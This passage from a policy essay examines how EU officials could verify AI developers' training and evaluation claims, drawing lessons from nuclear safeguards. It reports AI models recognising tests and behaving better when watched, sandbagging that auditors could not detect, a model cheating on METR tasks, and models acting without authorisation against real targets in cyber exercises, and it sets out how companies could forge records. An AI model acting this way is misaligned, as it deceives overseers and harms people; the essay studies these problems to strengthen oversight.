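The formula assumes that replay exposes every false segment it touches and that the company can't predict which segments the inspector will choose. Jia and colleagues had the checker focus on the largest weight changes, but a company that knows this rule can keep its false changes small. Replay is also likely to miss a short false part. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 replays have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and a short period of extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

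Above all, the company must lock its records before the inspector chooses which segment to check. Otherwise, if the inspector asks for segment 4,000, the company can load the genuine checkpoint from the start of that segment, train from there on the data it declared, and present the result as the next checkpoint. The segment will replay perfectly because the company did run that training, but it did so after the request, and the model on sale never passed through that checkpoint.

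Hashes prevent this. If the company sends officials a hash of each checkpoint as it saves it, the officials can later tell whether a file is the original, but the hash reveals nothing about the model. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes using hashes this way so that scientists can check each other's training runs. After each pass through the data, the trainer combines the hashes of all its checkpoints into one and posts it on a public ledger. A number that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the hash of the ledger's next entry, then determines which segments will be replayed. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest.

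This would also solve the storage problem, but developers of large language models would need to post a hash every day or every week instead of once per pass through their data. They often go through most of their data only once, so a single pass could last the entire run.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the company made the hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger built from hashes and acknowledges this limit. An auditor can confirm that the dataset, the starting weights, the finished model and the reported scores all match the ledger, but the ledger doesn't prove that any step of the training was correct. A false record hashed on the first day would still match its hash, so officials would still need to replay part of the training.

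### Proofs made during training

Recent research has tried to reduce the compute that replay needs or to replace replay with mathematical proof. *OVIG* (2026) uses the older method, in which a group of checkers repeats the training between two checkpoints the company has already committed to and allows for noise from different chips.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved much of the checking into the training run. After every update, their program computes a compact fingerprint of the weights and adds it, with a hash of the data, to a chain of signed records. It also immediately replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The program detected with near certainty when data had been added, removed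 or swapped in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

That is the most practical result so far, but it is still some way from what the AI Office needs. Liu and Sharma's largest model had a hundredth of the parameters in the example above, and they trained it on two chips. The fast version of their system is also reliable only if the trainer can't tamper with a deliberately scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines. Academics competing on a public leaderboard may accept that risk, but a regulator would be unwise to, because the company under inspection employs some of the world's best programmers and has models that are good at breaking software.

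Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that assumption. They allow someone to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, so a company could in theory prove that it trained a model as declared without showing officials the weights or training text. This would answer most of industry's objections about trade secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which a provider first commits to its data and weights and auditors later ask questions about them.

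The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters, and the model in the example has 20,000 times as many. They also cite a 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and colleagues, who state in its title that such verification is possible for frontier training, but nobody appears to have done it at that scale.

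*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs of a single property, which can require far less computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose the second kind in *zkLLMPoT* because they consider proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. In their system, the company commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then picks some texts, and the company proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. Proving the operations they covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An official could use this to confirm a score without seeing the weights, but would learn nothing about how the company produced them.

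Full proofs may become practical first for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pre-training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* calls the less compute-intensive forms of fine-tuning the natural starting point, because they change only a small add-on and leave the large model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach and also has the trainer commit to its data beforehand. Random replay is weakest for fine-tuning, since a few dishonest steps can do a lot of damage, so proofs would help an inspector more here than the small scale of fine-tuning suggests.

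Verifying reinforcement learning remains largely unsolved. Shavit's scheme leaves the problem open, and Choi and colleagues say theirs doesn't apply to reinforcement learning because a trainer can't commit to data that don't exist until the model produces them. The trainer could hash each batch of the model's attempts as it arrives, much as Liu and Sharma do with ordinary data. The hashes would show which attempts went into the training, but not whether the model made them or who decided the scores.

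### From the last checkpoint to the product

Even perfect verification of a training run doesn't show that the resulting model is the one running in the online service most customers use. If officials obtain access to the weights and the hosting machines, they can hash the file in use and compare the result with the hash of the last checkpoint in the training record. However, companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if they have done nothing wrong. The officials would then have to repeat the compression and check whether they get the same file.

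Officials with less access can send the same prompts to the stored model and to the service and compare the answers. They should use ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised an official's account could connect it to a different model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct solution, in which chips issue receipts that show which model they are running, but officials can't assume that a provider has such chips.

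### Data and runs that nobody declared

Choi and colleagues also secretly added data to one segment of a GPT-2 run, in one case 50 per cent more text of the same kind and in another 5 per cent of computer code. The memory test didn't detect the additions, because an inspector can't test a model on text that the company never mentioned. However, the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and replay confirmed that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments.

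An official who already suspects that a company trained its model on a particular text can start from that text instead. The usual test compares how well the model predicts the text with how well it predicts similar texts it can't have seen, such as later articles by the same writer. If the model does much better on the suspect text, it was probably trained on it. Officials could begin with works from the listed pirate sites, which the Code's copyright chapter requires signatories to keep their crawlers off. But a popular book also circulates in quotations, reviews and legal copies, so a positive result doesn't show where the company got the words.

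A negative result shows even less, because a model's memory of a text fades. Liu and Sharma point out that even if a model retains everything the company declared, it may also have been trained on undeclared data.

Training logs make these tests stronger, but they can also be misleading. Choi and colleagues mention earlier research in which forged training records for small networks supported false claims about the data used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) treats a log as valid if each recorded step is within a set tolerance of the recalculated step. A tolerance wide enough to allow for hardware noise may also allow a log of a slightly different training run to pass.

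A hidden training run is harder to find than hidden data. A company could train a very large model in secret, use it to write the training text for a smaller one, and sell the smaller one. Officials could replay every segment of the smaller model's training, find each one correct, and confirm that the dataset and checkpoints match their hashes. The declared total would still leave out the computation that generated the text, and the smaller model's logs would not show how much that was or what the larger model could do.

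Shavit describes a simpler way to hide a long training run, which is to report it as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. This could keep every declared total below 10^25 FLOP. It is also easier to detect, provided the first checkpoint of each run still exists. Jia and colleagues used a standard statistical test to distinguish random starting weights from trained ones. On average, the test detected the difference after seven training steps in one of their networks and after one step in the other. A company that claimed that weights already trained for weeks were random would fail this test immediately.

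To show that no undeclared run took place, a developer would have to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this "compute accounting". The developer proves what each job was, and the jobs must add up to the full capacity of its data centres. In the earlier example, it would have to attribute the unexplained 25 days to particular jobs and show that none of them contributed to the model. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way, but chip use is harder to account for because chips switch thousands of times a day between serving customers, running experiments and training.

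The method also requires someone to know a company's full computing capacity, but the company can rent chips from another firm, in another country, through a subsidiary. For this reason, Shavit wanted governments to track every advanced chip from the factory to its owner. The AI Act contains no such provision.

Until somebody builds such a register, officials have to rely on records that the company did not write alone, such as cloud invoices, electricity bills and orders for chips. Erben and colleagues note that the firms that rent out computing power could verify how much a developer used without seeing its secrets. An invoice for 30,000 chips in a month when the company declared no training would justify asking questions, but by itself it would be weak evidence of undeclared training, because serving a popular chatbot can use as many chips.

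Employees can explain what the chips were doing. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to verify computation. Engineers name large runs, so an informant who gives officials a run's name tells them which of the scheduler's records to request. If the company agreed to interviews, an official could also ask two engineers separately what the cluster was running between day 36 and day 60, then compare their answers with each other and with the log. But either engineer could be mistaken, and few employees see more than their own part of a project, so testimony is better for showing officials where to look than for establishing how much computation a company used.

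### What works now and what needs preparation

The AI Office could start by checking the arithmetic for any model whose provider answers its requests. For this it needs the parameter and token counts, the speed of the run, the scheduler's records and the invoices, all of which a well-run company is likely to have. It can also test whether a finished model was trained on particular texts, and compare the service the provider sells with the stored weights.

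It could also replay segments of past runs if the checkpoints still exist. This evidence would be weaker than the formula suggests, because the company would have chosen which checkpoints to keep and might have made some of them recently. It would still have some value, because forging even part of a run takes skill and computation, and the forger has to guess which tests the officials will use. The officials would also need suitable chips. To reduce how many they need, Choi and colleagues suggest that the company retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The officials then pick one of the shorter segments, and the process repeats until the segment is small enough to check independently.

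The stronger methods all require the company to have hashed its checkpoints, derived the order of the data from a hash, or run a program like Liu and Sharma's during training. The company can't do these things after the run is finished, so a model trained in 2026 without them will be hard to verify for as long as it stays on the market.

Hashes are the obvious place to start because they take almost no effort to produce and reveal no secrets. When a provider notifies the Commission that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office could ask the provider for a hash of the dataset before training and a hash of each checkpoint when it is saved. The Code doesn't require this, and it is doubtful whether a request for information can oblige a company to create future records. But the AI Office chairs the taskforce of signatories and could propose the practice there. If a company later deleted a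 checkpoint, the AI Office would still have the hash and could ask what had happened to the file.

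## Checking evaluation reports against the model

Even if hashes and replays convince officials that they have the right weights, they still need to check the Model Report's claims about what the model can do. They can rerun the company's tests, which takes far less computation than replaying a training run. But a test score depends on the test setup as well as the model, so officials who use a different setup may get a very different score from the one an honest company reported.

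### What has to be the same

To reproduce an evaluation result, an official needs the version of the model that the company tested, the test items, the elicitation methods, the tools the model could use, the scoring rule and the settings of any safeguards. The Code makes reproducibility part of the standard for evaluations. In the text republished by the Future of Life Institute, a company can demonstrate reproducibility by giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation methods. This is one of several examples, and a company may point to peer review or a public API instead, so an official who wants everything listed above will have to ask for it.

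It can be hard to tell which version of a model an evaluation score describes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change significantly in the last weeks before release, so a score may belong to a version that was never released.

Depending on the test setup, OpenAI could truthfully have reported very different scores for its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, both published on the day of the model's launch in September 2026. They come from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored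 62.7 per cent. In the other, it kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, and it scored 99.9 per cent. Changing how much reasoning the testers allowed moved the score between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, but in the other the score never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning switched off.

OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The developer usually knows best how to get the highest performance from its own model, so officials with a general-purpose set-up may well measure less capability than the company could. This is a problem for enforcement because a company that wants to release a dangerous model has a reason to report low scores, and a weak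 retest would seem to confirm them.

A comparison can also be misleading when both scores are accurate. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the Sol score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. A provider could make the same kind of comparison in a Model Report so that a new model looks no riskier than an old one. Officials who reran both tests would get the same scores, and would find the problem only if they compared the set-ups.

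The amount of computation allowed in a test has a similar effect. Testers normally cap how long a model may work on a task to keep the test affordable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says that raising the cap rarely changed results until recently, because many models soon got stuck. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 newer models on seven benchmarks with different caps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the cap, the reported score is a minimum, as The Decoder explains in its account of AISI's work.

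Officials and the company can agree on every answer a model gave and still disagree about the score. METR (2026) estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using prohibited methods. When METR counted cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Sol's rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had found in a public model with that test harness, but the problem is general. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

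Simpler scoring choices also affect the reported score. Many reports give the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in several attempts. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt will solve about 67 per cent of them at least once in five attempts. Either figure is close to useless to an inspector unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

### Twenty per cent or thirty-one

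Suppose a company's Model Report gives a success rate of 20 per cent on 100 cyberattack tasks. Officials match the set-up as closely as they can and find a rate of 31 per cent on another 100 tasks of the same kind. The model looks about one and a half times as capable as the company claimed, but some of the difference may be due to chance.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the testers drew new tasks. For the difference between these two rates, it is

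√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points. The gap of 11 points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 7 times in 100. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5 before they call a difference significant. The convention is somewhat arbitrary, but a Model Report may contain dozens of scores, and an official who checked 20 honest ones would expect to find one or two gaps this large.

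If the officials ran about 140 tasks and still found 31 per cent, the gap would reach the conventional threshold. But their extra tasks wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the company's figure, which has a standard error of 4 points because it rests on only 100 tasks. The company would have to run more tasks too, or supply more of the results it already has.

A better approach is to compare results task by task. Suppose the officials rerun the company's own 100 tasks and again solve 31 to the company's 20, with 18 solved by both. The results then differ on 15 tasks, of which the officials alone solved 13 and the company alone solved 2. If the two tests were equally good at bringing out the model's ability, each of those 15 tasks would be equally likely to be solved by either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than the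 same totals gave before, because both sides used the same tasks and so neither could have drawn easier ones.

Transcripts of the 13 tasks can then help explain the gap. AISI warns that pass rates don't show how a model solved a task, and that agent tests rely on a lot of software that can go wrong. An official might find that a tool crashed in the company's run, that the model refused to try the task, or that the company marked a success as a failure. Only the last suggests that the company misreported, and a faulty scoring program could also have caused it. But the few samples attached to the Model Report are chosen at random, so the official would have to request these transcripts by task number, and the company may not have kept them.

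The drawback of rerunning the same tasks is that the model may have seen the answers in training. Officials need fresh tasks to detect this, so they should ideally use both sets and keep the results separate.

A significant gap between the officials' score and the company's doesn't prove that the company lied. The officials may have written better prompts, allowed more attempts or given the model a tool the company hadn't thought of. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, even though nobody misreported anything. But the company may still have breached the Code, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. If officials get 31 per cent with widely available tools, the company may have reported its 20 per cent accurately but tested the model inadequately. Inadequate testing is probably easier for the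 AI Office to prove than lying, because the Office doesn't have to show what anyone at the company knew.

### What each level of access can show

An official who can only send prompts can't do all of this. Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into levels and treat information about the model separately. The table applies their categories to checking a Model Report.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can check |
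|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; at best, use a version without safeguards | Whether reported scores recur; whether a claimed inability or refusal holds |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Also see how likely the model considered each possible word, and fine-tune it on their own data | Whether a low score hides an ability that further training brings out |
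| Full internals ("white-box") | Also inspect and alter the values the model computes, and train it in any way they choose | Whether the model has hidden behaviour that its answers don't reveal |
| Internal information | Read the company's full test reports, transcripts and details of safeguards | Whether the company left out unfavourable results |

The last row matters most for catching selective reporting, and access to the model can't replace it, because even an evaluator with the complete weights can't tell how many tests the company ran. Charnock and colleagues note that before METR published one of its evaluations, OpenAI assured METR that the findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That assurance was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

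Charnock and colleagues combine the two kinds of access into three packages. The first provides queries and basic information, including access to versions of the model without safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. They consider this the least that the Code allows. The second adds fine-tuning and details of the company's test methods, and they think the leading companies could offer it now. The third adds the full test reports and white-box access, which means access to the model's internals. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The AI Office's powers appear to cover such access, so it could be the first to try it.

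Evaluators also need enough time with the model. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had a week or less with two Claude models in 2025. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed.

Evaluators often acknowledge what their tests can't establish. When METR evaluated Sol, it had access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the unedited written reasoning, which was more than it had for o3 a year earlier. It still concluded that nobody can tell from a normal pre-release evaluation whether a model is learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out "requires deep access to internal systems".

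### Models that recognise a test

Testers have long worried that a company might prepare a model for an inspection. A newer problem is that the model may recognise the inspection without the company's help. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the first as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and their successors are probably better at this.

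Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that it does, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations not used in training, which covered more than 180 situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

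However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they treated the situation as a test and more if they treated it as real. The researchers concluded that some of the improvement might come from the models' awareness of being tested. The 0.4 per cent result is therefore accurate, but the rate when customers use the models may be higher, and the study can't show by how much.

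For an inspector, this is worse than an ordinary measurement error, because if officials repeat the test, the model will probably recognise it and behave well again. Their result will then match the company's and seem to confirm it. Repeating a test can help catch invented scores and careless testing, but it can't show that the test predicts how the model behaves outside testing.

Good results also become difficult to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned, but acknowledges in its system card (the safety report published with a model) that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show. OpenAI may well be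 right, but officials couldn't settle the question by running the same tests.

One partial remedy is to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test. This works only while that reasoning includes what influences the model's behaviour, and OpenAI has called for auditing methods that go beyond it. Another is to base tests on real work, which makes them harder to distinguish from actual use. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, and Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Officials could ask for a similar comparison using customer transcripts, subject to privacy law.

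Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a related danger. In December 2025, AISI reported on a game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably identify them from either their answers or their internals. A little further training on correct solutions worked best. It restored the hidden ability, though it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. This is a strong argument for permitting inspectors to fine-tune the model, and Charnock and colleagues include that permission in their second package.

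### Who chooses the tester

Other organisations already test the leading models, so the AI Office doesn't have to do all this testing itself. But the value of these organisations' work as a check on the company depends on who picks them, who decides what they see and whether they can publish an unwelcome result.

Under the Code, the company chooses its outside evaluators and can do without them if it finds nobody qualified. An open call lasting 20 business days can be enough to show that it looked, and the company then need only allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so this exemption could matter a great deal. Uuk considers the pool so small that, until August 2028, he would let people move straight from AI companies to testing models for the Commission.

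An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the company financially or in its management. That should rule out a firm that depends on one developer's fees, but it is less clear whether the rule excludes a firm with three developers as clients, which could lose all of them by gaining a reputation for harsh reports.

The Code does more to protect the publication of outside evaluators' findings after a model's release than before it. Once the model is on the market, the company must give a suitable number of these evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code sets no limit on delay for tests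 before release, which could still affect the decision to sell the model, and leaves publication to the contract between the company and the evaluator.

METR's report on Sol describes one such contract. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that these staff checked only for confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could have blocked any finding that relied on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had worked under the same terms on an earlier OpenAI model. There is no sign that OpenAI abused the arrangement, but an official reading a favourable report can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

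AISI is in a stronger position because it is a public body with its own budget and tests. Its tests of Astra, for example, gave a less favourable result than OpenAI's. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised targets. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. AISI then tested an early version of Astra in its own simulations, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and found that it attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol.

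These results seem to conflict, but both can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. An official who reran OpenAI's test would probably have confirmed its zero. A tester with different questions found the behaviour, and outsiders heard of it only because that tester was free to publish. Even so, AISI depends on companies for access to models before release and can't order them to change anything. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. The AI Office has that power, and could use AISI's published results as a reason to ask questions.

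Testing without safeguards also brings risks. In July 2026 AISI disclosed that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber exercise. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that the models would have the same opportunities as a human attacker. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten of the exercise's 122 runs. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. A company asked to hand an unfiltered model to the AI Office could fairly ask how the Office would contain it.

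In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could fill the largest gap in retesting, since someone who works inside a company for months can see tests that are left out of its reports. But the pledges are voluntary. Unless a company agrees otherwise by contract, it still decides whom to admit, which systems they can open and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. If the company also pays the evaluators' salaries, they would struggle to meet the Code's definition of independence.

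The AI Office could make the pledges more useful by asking companies that host embedded evaluators for a contract that lets the evaluators speak to regulators without permission. It could also ask for a list of every system the evaluators asked to see and could not, and neither document would reveal a trade secret.

Illinois law requires AI developers to have outside audits. In an audit, unlike a retest, the auditors normally compare what a company did with what it undertook to do. They work from internal records, so they may notice that a promised test never took place. However, a legal duty to have an audit doesn't guarantee that the auditor is independent. Wirecard, a German payments company, paid EY to audit it for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. An Illinois audit will deserve more trust if the company has less say over who the auditor is, which files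 the auditor sees and what is published. The AI Office has no role in these audits, but it can use Article 91 to request an audit report that bears on a provider's duties under the Act.

### What a retest can expose

Retesting is best at disproving claims that a model can't or won't do something. If a company says its model cannot complete a certain attack, one genuine success by officials refutes the claim. Similarly, one harmful request that gets through refutes a claim that a safeguard blocks every request of that kind. But a hundred failed attempts don't prove either claim, because the officials may not have found the right approach.

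Rerunning an evaluation can expose an invented score if the score is far enough from the real result. A company that reports 5 per cent will struggle to explain why its own tasks, tools and settings produce 40 per cent. Officials can also discover that a score came from a different version of the model, provided the company has kept the versions.

A company could make its model look safer than it is while keeping the discrepancy small enough to pass as chance. Suppose a model succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks, and the company runs seven tests of 100 fresh tasks each and reports only the lowest result, which will be about 24 per cent on average. Officials who then test the model themselves will typically find about 30 per cent, a gap of only one standard error. Every number in the company's report would be genuine, and the retest would not reveal that the company had chosen the lowest result.

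Officials can't tell by testing the model whether the company ran its own tests before release, as the Code requires, or made up a plausible number and ran them afterwards. They are also unlikely to repeat the most expensive studies, such as those in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The evidence in these cases is in the dated transcripts, the computing logs and the memories of the people who ran the tests. Officials could ask for the records and interview the staff, much as a drug inspector would ask for the patients' files behind a trial report.

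## How nuclear inspectors check declarations

The company under inspection writes its own dated transcripts and computing logs, which weakens them as evidence. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem since the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that countries don't divert civil uranium and plutonium to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, begin with a country's declaration. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the material, and since the 1990s they have also looked for undeclared material.

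### Auditing, measuring and sealing

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement requires the government to declare all its nuclear material and describe the plants that handle it. Each plant's operator keeps a ledger of the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors check a plant's nuclear material accounts against its operating records and the government's reports to the agency. Operating records are useful because engineers keep them to run the plant. For example, an inspector can use a reactor's log of the heat it produced to work out roughly how much plutonium its spent fuel should contain. The IAEA also matches each shipment that one plant reports with the receipt that another reports, so a plant that falsifies a shipment would need the other plant to make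 a matching false entry.

The inspectors then check the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also check the operator's instruments, for instance by having the operator measure standards that the IAEA supplies. The glossary lists tricks that these checks have to detect, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

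Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from opening it. If the seal is intact, the inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement.

At the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator measures everything on hand. The difference between the amount in the books and the amount measured is called "material unaccounted for":

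MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

This figure should be zero at a plant that handles only sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result needs investigating. It is almost never zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because material sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact.

The IAEA judges how serious a shortfall is using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Speed also matters, because a state with everything else ready could, by the IAEA's estimate, turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks.

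### Ten bombs within the margin of error

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. The books show 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 580 kg, the material unaccounted for is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 per cent at such a plant. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, ten times a significant quantity. With a standard error that large, even a plant that had diverted nothing would show a gap of at least 20 kg, in either direction, in about eight years out of ten.

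A thief who took 8 kg would hardly affect the figures. Suppose the IAEA investigated any shortfall so large that a plant with no theft would reach it only one year in twenty. The theft would raise the chance of an investigation from 5 to about 6 per cent. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if the thief took about 260 kg.

The figure of 8,000 kg comes from Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), which warned that inspectors at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms a year. According to SRS Watch (2023), another campaign group, Japan's electricity companies expect 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity, which would still mean an error of 66 kg. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* adds that a thief could take less than 8 kg a year and still accumulate enough for a bomb. These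 critics are right about the limits of accounting, but the Japanese government replied that accounting isn't the only safeguard.

One remedy is for the plant to balance its material accounts more often. If the same plant did so every month and kept the standard error at 1 per cent, each balance would cover about 670 kg and have a standard error of under 7 kg. The chance of detecting a sudden theft of 8 kg would rise to about one in three, though a thief could still avoid detection by taking a little each month.

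The other remedy is to watch the process as well as the totals. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the IAEA learned to do this. At its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969, inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings. The plant's commercial customers were paying for the plutonium recovered from their fuel, so their agents went further and began sending samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA later adopted this practice.

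A small plant at Karlsruhe in Germany produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, so 1 per cent of that was only 3 kg. The IAEA still had inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. They copied readings from the paper charts that tracked 25 of the plant's tanks, and used them to check what the operator said it had done. The charts belonged to the operator, but to hide a diversion it would have had to falsify several of them consistently. The inspectors also learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, which they could not have learned from the results alone. The filtering left specks of undissolved fuel out of the measurement and contributed to the plant's unexplained differences.

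### Iraq's undeclared programme

All of these methods test whether a declaration is correct. But a correct declaration can still leave out most of what matters, as inspectors found in Iraq in 1991.

Under Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the routine inspections did not cover.

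Even with the Security Council's backing, inspectors in Iraq struggled to get evidence. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired into the air as a team photographed lorries removing enrichment equipment from a site near Falluja. In September, officials held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the weapons programme.

More accurate measurement at the declared sites would not have exposed the programme, because the secret work was left out of the records and so caused no discrepancy in them.

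### North Korea's mismatched samples

The IAEA soon applied the lesson in North Korea, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but whose safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what followed. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel at Nyongbyon in a single campaign in 1990. The IAEA sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and by July it had found that the samples didn't match this account.

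Samples can reveal such a discrepancy because the proportions of plutonium's isotopes depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Waste from a batch of fuel should therefore match the plutonium extracted from it. One isotope also decays into americium at a fixed rate, which shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium, even if the operator has rewritten its logbook.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste North Korea had declared were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown. The analysis also suggested several reprocessing campaigns, but inspectors couldn't tell from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

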